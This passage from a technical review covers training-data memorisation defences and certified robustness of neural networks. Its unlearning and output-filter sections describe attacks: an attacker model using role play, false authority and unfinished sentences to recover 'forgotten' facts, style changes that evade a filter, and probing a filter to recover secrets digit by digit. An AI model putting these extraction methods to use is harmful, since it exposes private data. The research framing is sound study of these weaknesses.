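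Deduplication misses copies that differ more than the program allows. Morris and colleagues found that 1–2% of the passages in a web collection that its makers had already deduplicated became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens. A phone number that appears on twenty differently worded pages survives almost any deduplication. Deduplication also doesn't protect a record that appeared only once in the original data.

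### Output filters

An output filter stops memorised text from reaching the user without changing the model. The developer indexes short word sequences from the training data. Whenever the model is about to complete one of these sequences, the filter makes it choose another token or blocks the answer, so no indexed sequence appears word for word in the output.

Daphne Ippolito and others built such a filter in 2022 and showed how little it guarantees. Asking for the text in a different style, such as all capitals, got around it, and sometimes the ordinary prompt was enough because the model produced a slightly altered copy. Anyone who can download the weights can also run the model without the filter.

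A filter can even leak data that the model never memorised. Edoardo Debenedetti and others showed in 2023 that an attacker can use the filter to recover private keys from the training data. The attacker gets the model to repeat a candidate text and sees whether the filter intervenes. If the filter checks short enough sequences, the attacker can recover a nine-digit number one digit at a time. This takes at most 90 attempts, ten for each digit, whereas guessing the whole number could take a billion.

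### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data would do this exactly, but takes too much computation to repeat for every deletion request. Approximate methods instead train the existing model a little further. Some raise the model's loss on the unwanted text, some reward a plausible wrong answer, and some scramble the model's internal representation of the topic. All of them try to limit the damage to the rest of the model, for example by training on other data at the same time.

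The results depend on whether the model is supposed to forget the wording of a text or the information in it. On a benchmark of news articles, a model treated with the method in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reproduced the forgotten articles no more than a model retrained without them did, and it kept 91% of the original model's usefulness. When models were tested with questions about the articles, no method matched the retrained model without losing at least a third of the original model's usefulness.

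In December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), which appeared that August. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then used four unlearning methods to try to remove what the model had learned about two of those authors, who accounted for 40 of the questions.

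A second language model wrote prompts to get the answers back, and rewrote those that failed. It used eight approaches, including role play, false claims of authority and unfinished sentences. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. Forget quality in the table is a standard measure of how closely the model resembles one that never trained on the two authors, where 1 is the best score.

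| Method | What it does | Forget quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | penalises the old answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | also rewards made-up alternatives | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | redirects internal representations | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

The headline figure is thus the average for the worst of four methods. It shows that a model with high forget quality can still reveal the answers, but it probably overstates how much the models remembered. A model that never trained on the two authors would still score above zero, because some answers are easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues highlight the example of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose birthplace is Kuwait City.

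The scoring may add to the problem. Scores correlated strongly (0.924) with the number of words a response shared with the true answer. A response that names the wrong city but repeats "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in" shares most of its words with the correct answer. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Plain questions in seven other languages extracted the facts only 2.95% of the time. This low rate may not hold elsewhere, since *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting often fails to carry over to distant languages and scripts.

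*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that a test should give the model as little new information as possible, because new information may teach the model the answers the test is meant to recover. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem in 2024 by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts and then asking about others that could not be deduced from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

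Anthropic obtained similar evidence in November 2026 without retraining the models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researchers tested 23 models that had unlearned hacking knowledge, some of which now did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. In 14 models, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the model had previously answered correctly. In a few models, resetting dozens of about 460,000 neurons brought suppressed answers back. This kind of unlearning mostly blocks access to the knowledge, which may deter a casual user but gives little protection once the weights are public.

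A more promising approach is to keep facts out of the weights. *Co-LMLM* (2026) trains a model to look up facts in an external memory, so that developers can remove a fact by deleting its entry. On the same invented authors, deletion passed the standard forgetting test without making the model less useful. The method only works for facts that the developer manages to keep in the memory, and any detail stored in the weights during training is as hard to remove as before.

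### Data that appears once

A text that appears once in a dataset can still pass through training many times, and the ImageNet and news experiments showed that models can then strongly memorise single examples. For a text that passes through training once, the best evidence is from Hayes and colleagues, who found a faint trace that a strong attack could often detect but no realistic way to extract the text.

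That finding may not hold for the largest models. Risk rises with the number of weights and falls with the amount of training data, and nobody has measured the net effect at commercial scale, where a single strong attack would require training a hundred or more such models. The averages are also a poor guide to the risk for private records. The texts most vulnerable to the attack tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words, and texts seen late in training were more exposed. A medical letter in the final stage of training could be at much greater risk than a typical web page.

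Developers could find out more cheaply by planting thousands of different canaries, once each, at known points in a commercial training run. This would show how well a model of that size memorises random secrets after one exposure. It would not set an upper limit for real records, because an attacker who knows enough of the text around a real record may be able to extract it more easily than a canary.

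## Deterministic proofs of robustness for trained networks

There are two ways to prove with certainty that a network is robust at some input. One is to run a verifier, a program that analyses a trained network and tries to prove that no change to the input within a given radius alters the network's answer. The other is to design the network so that its output can only change slowly as the input changes. The proof then takes almost no computation, but the restriction limits what the network can learn.

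### Interval bounds and branch-and-bound

Many networks consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a network with two inputs and two such neurons might answer "A" when its score is positive. The original input is (0.5, 0.4), and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.1. The simplest verification method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each quantity in turn.

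| Quantity | Formula | Original value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x₁ | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Input x₂ | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neuron h₁ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Neuron h₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score | h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The lower bound on the score is −0.1, which is negative, so the method fails to prove robustness. But no allowed input produces that score, because it would require both h₁ = 0.7, which happens only at x₁ = 0.4, and h₂ = 0.3, which happens only at x₁ = 0.6. Interval bounds do not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs.

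The error in the intervals grows with depth. Suppose a layer turns two numbers u and v into (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, and all its neurons stay positive, so ReLU has no effect. Applying the layer twice gives back u and v. But the intervals get √2 times wider at each layer, so they are twice as wide as they should be after two layers and 1,024 times as wide after 20.

Considering separate cases gives a better answer. In the small network, h₁ is always x₁ + x₂ because that sum stays positive. Only h₂ can be either on or off:

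- If h₂ is off, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.5.
- If h₂ is on, the score is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.1.

The score is positive in both cases, so no allowed change alters the answer.

Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons give more than a billion. Practical verifiers therefore start with tighter bounds, written as linear functions of the inputs instead of single numbers. In the example, h₂ never exceeds 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075, which proves that the score is at least 0.1. If such bounds are too loose to prove robustness for a larger network, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off, and computes new bounds for each. It drops any case where the new bounds prove robustness and splits the rest again.

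### Why exact verification is hard

Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. It is NP-hard because a small ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a hard logic puzzle. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a, or not b, or c", holds.

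If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 when the clause "a or not b or c" fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron per clause, a network can count the failed clauses, and a few more neurons can detect inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. If an attacker may set every input anywhere between 0 and 1, an exact verifier must either find an input of 0s and 1s with no failed clauses, which solves the puzzle, or prove that none exists, which shows that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast and exact for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, which no known algorithm does.

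NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen tools on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months using Anthropic's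 coding agent, Claude Code.

The largest network was VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. Some of its 18 properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, some in under ten seconds. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of neurons that the allowed changes could switch on or off matters more, and very small changes switch few.

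Vision transformers were much harder to verify, although the two in the competition had only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each. They classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Transformers rely on attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a verifier cannot simply split each neuron into two linear cases. The radius was 1/255, a single brightness level. The test left out images that a strong attack could break or that a simple method could prove robust. Of the remaining 200 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 123 and Vibecheck solved 111, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

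A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That may be correct, since neither the attack nor any of the tools found a counterexample. But Ladner and colleagues warn that this test may not expose faulty verifiers, because it leaves out nearly all images with known adversarial examples. A program that always answered "robust" would also have scored 200. On larger CIFAR-100 networks, ACT solved only 49 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 160. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure.

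Including interval bounds in the training loss can make a network easier to verify. The table shows four seven-layer convolutional networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
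| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the true robustness of the standard network is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wider network is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The verifier timed out too often to establish which is more robust. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network. Nobody can prove that the adversarially trained network is the more robust of the two, although it may well be.

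### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is also NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy but usually gives a huge overestimate. Designers can instead build every layer to have a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1.

The proof of robustness then needs only the network's scores. Suppose it gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog", its second choice, 0.5. An attacker has to close this margin of 0.4. The smallest change to the scores that does so lowers "cat" by 0.2 and raises "dog" by 0.2, which has an ℓ2 norm of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. The scores can move at most L times as far as the input, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so the input has to move by at least 0.28/L. For a margin M, the certified radius is

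R = M / (L√2).

A large margin proves little about robustness unless L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, yet a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A network with an L of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins while the network's design keeps L at 1.

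Even when every layer has a constant of 1, the product can be a poor bound. Suppose one layer halves the second of two numbers and the next halves the first. Each layer has a constant of 1, but together they halve both numbers. After 20 such layers, the true constant is 1/1,024, and the margins have shrunk by the same factor. The formula uses L = 1, so it gives a radius 1,024 times too small.

Orthogonal layers avoid this loss because they only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves ℓ2 distances. The sum-and-difference layer from earlier is orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound is still exactly 1 after 20 copies of it, whereas the interval bounds are 1,024 times too wide. ReLU would reintroduce the loss by setting negative numbers to zero, so designers often replace it with functions such as the absolute value, which removes only a number's sign.

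*LiST* argues that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often stops a network from reaching the large margins that certification needs. Researchers have proved that suitable designs can approximate every single-output function with a constant of 1, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether this extends to several outputs, which multi-class classifiers need. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

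### LipNeXt

Until 2026, most networks of this kind had fewer than 100 million weights, and making them larger helped little. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed two practical obstacles to training larger networks. The first was the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal, since an ordinary training step destroys that property. Many earlier designs rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, approximated with at most five extra matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the data, it corrects the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

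The second obstacle was convolution, which takes a lot of computation to keep length-preserving. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts, which move information between neighbouring positions. Each layer holds many numbers at each position in the image, and the default version shifts a quarter of them by one position, split among four directions. Shifting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

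These changes made training much faster for a network of a given size. One pass through ImageNet on eight H100 chips took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion weights, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million. The table shows the ImageNet results, for which Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt at each ℓ2 radius. Radius 1 is the usual choice in research on randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

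| Network | Weights | Generated images | Unaltered (36/255 model) | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered (radius-1 model) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

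### What the extra size bought

The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights as BRONet and certifies 3.6 points more at 36/255 when neither uses generated images. Some of that gain may come from LipNeXt's better design, so 3.6 points probably overestimates the effect of size. Adding generated images to BRONet's training data gained 3.1 points without extra weights, which leaves the LipNeXt trained without them only 0.5 points ahead. LipNeXt has a clearer advantage on unaltered images, with 57.0% accuracy against BRONet's 52.3%.

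LipNeXt might gain from generated images as well, since it did on the much smaller CIFAR-10. Without generated images there, increasing its size from 64 million to 256 million weights raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a small dataset. With generated images, a version with 512 million weights reached 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. It classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly, close to the accuracy of an ordinary network.

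The gain at radius 1 looks larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%, but the comparison is with LiResNet, an older and weaker network than BRONet. Hu and colleagues give no radius-1 result for BRONet.

The LipNeXt paper describes the model's gains from size as "non-saturating". The best evidence comes from experiments on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 64 million to a billion weights raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and each doubling of the weights added between 1.6 and 2.0 points. Increasing the depth from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and increasing it again to 128 layers lost 0.1. The claim therefore holds for width over the range tested, but not for depth.

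Certified accuracy can keep rising with network size but too slowly to solve the problem. On the full ImageNet, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. If every further doubling also added 0.9 points at 36/255, certifying half of the images at that radius would take about ten more doublings, or roughly two trillion weights. A single doubling is weak evidence for this projection, although some theorems predict that robustness needs many more weights than accuracy alone. Adding training data may help more for now. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy, although that growth is also only logarithmic.

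The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is a more immediate problem. Ordinary networks classify well over 80% of ImageNet images correctly, while the two-billion-weight LipNeXt classifies 57.0% correctly when trained for the small radius and 41.0% when trained for the large one. Its certified accuracy cannot exceed these figures. Hu and colleagues report no attacks on LipNeXt, so it is unclear how many of the correctly classified but uncertified images an attacker could make it misclassify.

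### How small the certified changes are

Hu and colleagues do not state the resolution of their ImageNet inputs. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change evenly across them, each value changes by the total divided by the square root of that number, about 388. A radius of 36/255 then allows a change of 0.09 brightness levels per value on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and a radius of 1 allows 0.66. At half that height and width, both figures would double.

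An image file normally stores brightness in whole levels, so an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 could change at most 1,296 of the values, fewer than 1%, by one level each. With a radius of 1, the attacker could change 65,025 values, or 43%, by one level each, or change a single value from 0 to 255. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 12 at this resolution, far larger than either radius. LipNeXt's certificates are mathematically strong but cover much smaller changes than those in the standard attack tests.

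### Errors in the proofs themselves

Certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the published code of an earlier certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than would be possible if the certificates were correct. One common source of error is estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant with a procedure that approaches it from below. Stopping the procedure early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

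Rounding could also affect LipNeXt, because its speed depends partly on training with a 16-bit number format. Each of its 32 layers multiplies by an orthogonal matrix three times. If, for illustration, rounding let each multiplication stretch distances by 0.1%, the bound on the whole network would rise from 1 to about 1.10, and the certified radii would have to shrink by 9%. A rigorous upper bound on how much each finished matrix can stretch distances would remove this uncertainty.

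Verifiers can also be wrong. One test in the 2026 competition used networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave eight wrong or unsupported answers on the test's 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers want every tool that reports a network as robust to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

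## Randomised smoothing and guarantees beyond small pixel changes

Deterministic proofs depend on the inner workings of a network, which limits the networks they can handle. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design, but each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

### From a vote to a radius

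Smoothing turns an existing classifier f, the base classifier, into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ for every colour value.
2. Classify every noisy copy with f.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.

If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much. The first guarantee of this kind came from differential privacy, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 norm below R alters the smoothed answer, where

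R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case for the defender. With two classes, this is a base classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the winner's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% at r = 0.5, 63% at r = 1 and 50% at r = 1.16. With any other classifier that has the same initial vote shares, the winner keeps at least as large a share after the same change. A larger radius can't be proved from the vote shares alone, because the worst classifier is consistent with them.

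The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224-by-224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, which is 167 times the certified radius.

### Sampling error

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. It uses a small batch of noisy copies of the input to identify the likely top class, then a larger fresh batch to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A. Most implementations then set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

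Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 copies in the large batch "cat", the true p_A could be slightly below 1. The lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is the value of p at which 100,000 "cat" labels in a row would have a 0.1% chance. Solving p^100,000 = 0.001 gives p ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, however robust the classifier is. Using a million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

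Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. But with 100,000 unanimous votes, the chance can be cut to one in a billion without more samples, and the largest radius that can be certified falls only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ.

Mistakes in applying the theorem are a more practical danger. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote "cat", only 9% of all copies support "cat", but it is easy to put 0.9 into the formula by mistake. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) give an example where this mistake produces a radius of 0.19 although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found answers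 that changed inside the radii calculated this way for a published filter. Counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid.

### Results on ImageNet

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and others instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and passed the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and pretrained classifier together can serve as the base classifier.

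The denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and produces a picture unlike the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the noise that caused the most damaging of these errors. Certifying large radii requires a high noise level σ, which lowers accuracy at small radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, therefore trained a second network to select σ for each image. They smoothed that network too, to certify that an attacker cannot change the selected σ. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

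| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | – | 19% |
| Pretrained denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Pretrained denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Denoiser, σ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on its worst errors | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

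The second row has a zero because sampling 10,000 copies limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 1.6. Choosing σ for each image avoids the zero, but at every radius in the table one of the fixed settings does better.

The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images. At radius 0.5, their method beat a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images by six images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already reported 53.0% at radius 1.5 in *DiffSmooth*. Results for the same method also vary between studies. At radius 0.5, Sun and colleagues measured 64.4% for the pretrained denoiser, while *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reported 51.6% for what appears to be the same denoiser and classifier.

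Even the lower figures are well above those of deterministic certificates. At radius 1.0, the pretrained denoiser certifies 52.4% of images, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. At 36/255, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% by smoothing a ResNet-50, while LipNeXt, a much larger network, certifies 41.2%. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its proof has no sampling error.

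### The cost per image

Cohen and colleagues took about 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies and a single graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours. Sun and colleagues report taking 14 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 image on a newer card, using 10,000 copies and a denoiser.

Researchers proposed three ways to reduce this computation in 2026. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula for how noise spreads through the network, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The paper offers a theoretical justification, but the formula treats the network as nearly linear around the image, which is reasonable for small noise but doubtful for the large noise that smoothing uses.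 If the approximation is poor, the certified radius could be too large.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict the vote from the unaltered image. They use a separate set of images to measure how much this network overestimates the winning class's share of the vote, then subtract a safety margin from its later predictions. One run of the network replaces up to 10,000 runs of the classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of full sampling. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved as much computation as the preparation required.

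Zargarbashi and colleagues' method needs less preparation. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. The system then approves an image if the classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy is above the threshold. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are both approved and vulnerable to an attack that changes the classifier's answer.

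| ℓ2 radius | Full smoothing | Average-case certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | – |

The certificate itself takes one run instead of 1,950. Including the 50 runs that choose the label, the total falls from 2,000 to 51.

An average guarantee is much weaker than one for each image. The 5% is a share of all inputs, and at radius 0.5 the system approves only 29% of them, so up to 17% of the approved answers could be open to attack without breaking the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a far lower rate, 0.26% of inputs. Their guarantee assumes that the original images are typical of normal use, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter could concentrate on those the system wrongly approves. Park and colleagues' guarantee is also an average over typical images. Such certificates are better suited to auditing a large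 dataset than to protecting a system that attackers can query at will.

### Why more pixels make ℓ∞ certificates harder

If an attacker changes each of d colour values by ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The radius of 1.16 from the worked example covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 5.4/255 on a 32-by-32 image, but only 0.76/255 on a 224-by-224 one. Certifying the standard 8/255 on the larger image requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

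Smoothing does poorly against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, even on small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 covers every such change, and the best classifier in Sun and colleagues' comparison certifies 8.8% of images at that radius. A network trained with interval bounds certifies 35.49% at 8/255.

Three groups asked in 2020 whether another kind of noise would avoid the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently for each input value from the same distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d values and compares the total with a threshold. Raising each value by ε raises the total by εd, while the noise typically moves the total by only σ√d because most of the noise cancels out. The certifiable ℓ∞ radius therefore shrinks as 1/√d for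 all such noise. For votes of 99% and 1%, their bound allows at most about three times the radius that Gaussian noise achieves.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the requirement of independence. They proved that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of an image's d values, so the noise eventually obscures the image as d increases. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on certified accuracy that applies to every noise distribution, including those that vary with the image.

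All three results concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier, or for every one with the observed votes. A real network may be much more robust than the worst such classifier, so the theorems limit what can be proved from votes but are weak evidence of how robust smoothed networks are. The limit doesn't apply to methods that examine the network's weights.

A certifier can also use more than one set of votes. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling, which adds votes under a second noise distribution. Under assumptions about the base classifier, its ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. This avoids the barrier in theory, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine how many ImageNet images the method could certify at 8/255. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified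 Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each separately. For equal halves, this raises the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius by a factor of 2.8, but the limit still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's height and width allows roughly twice the σ. This doubles the certified ℓ2 radius but leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. Higher resolution therefore need not make certification harder, but it doesn't help certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

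### Whether a norm ball is the right set of changes

The usual certificates cover a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of the original. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) object in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* that most of these changes never occur in reality, while natural changes fall outside the ball. Moving a single vertical edge between black and white by one pixel changes 672 values in a 224-by-224 colour image and has an ℓ2 norm of about 26. A ball large enough to include that harmless shift would also include images in which an attacker has repainted a 15-by-15-pixel square, which could hide a distant traffic light. A proof for a small ball therefore guarantees little about how a model will behave in use.

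Niazi and colleagues add more noise in the directions in which similar images vary most. They find these directions from the 500 training images closest to the input. The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. In a test of smile detection on 100 photographs of faces, the method certified 92% at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

The two percentages cover different sets of changes, so comparing them does not show which classifier is more robust. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions, and a typical pixel attack falls outside it. The proof also assumes that the noise shape stays fixed when the image changes, but a deployed system receives only the altered image and would calculate a new shape from it. The certificate does not cover this case.

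For rotations, the defender can randomise the angle instead of the pixels. The attacker controls only one number, so the number of pixels no longer matters. If the angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the winning class gets 99% of the votes, the same formula gives a radius of about 23 degrees. Real certificates have a smaller radius to allow for rounding, because rotating a digital image twice is not quite the same as rotating it once by the total angle. Niazi and colleagues cite several certificates for such transformations and note that each covers only the transformations its designers chose in advance.

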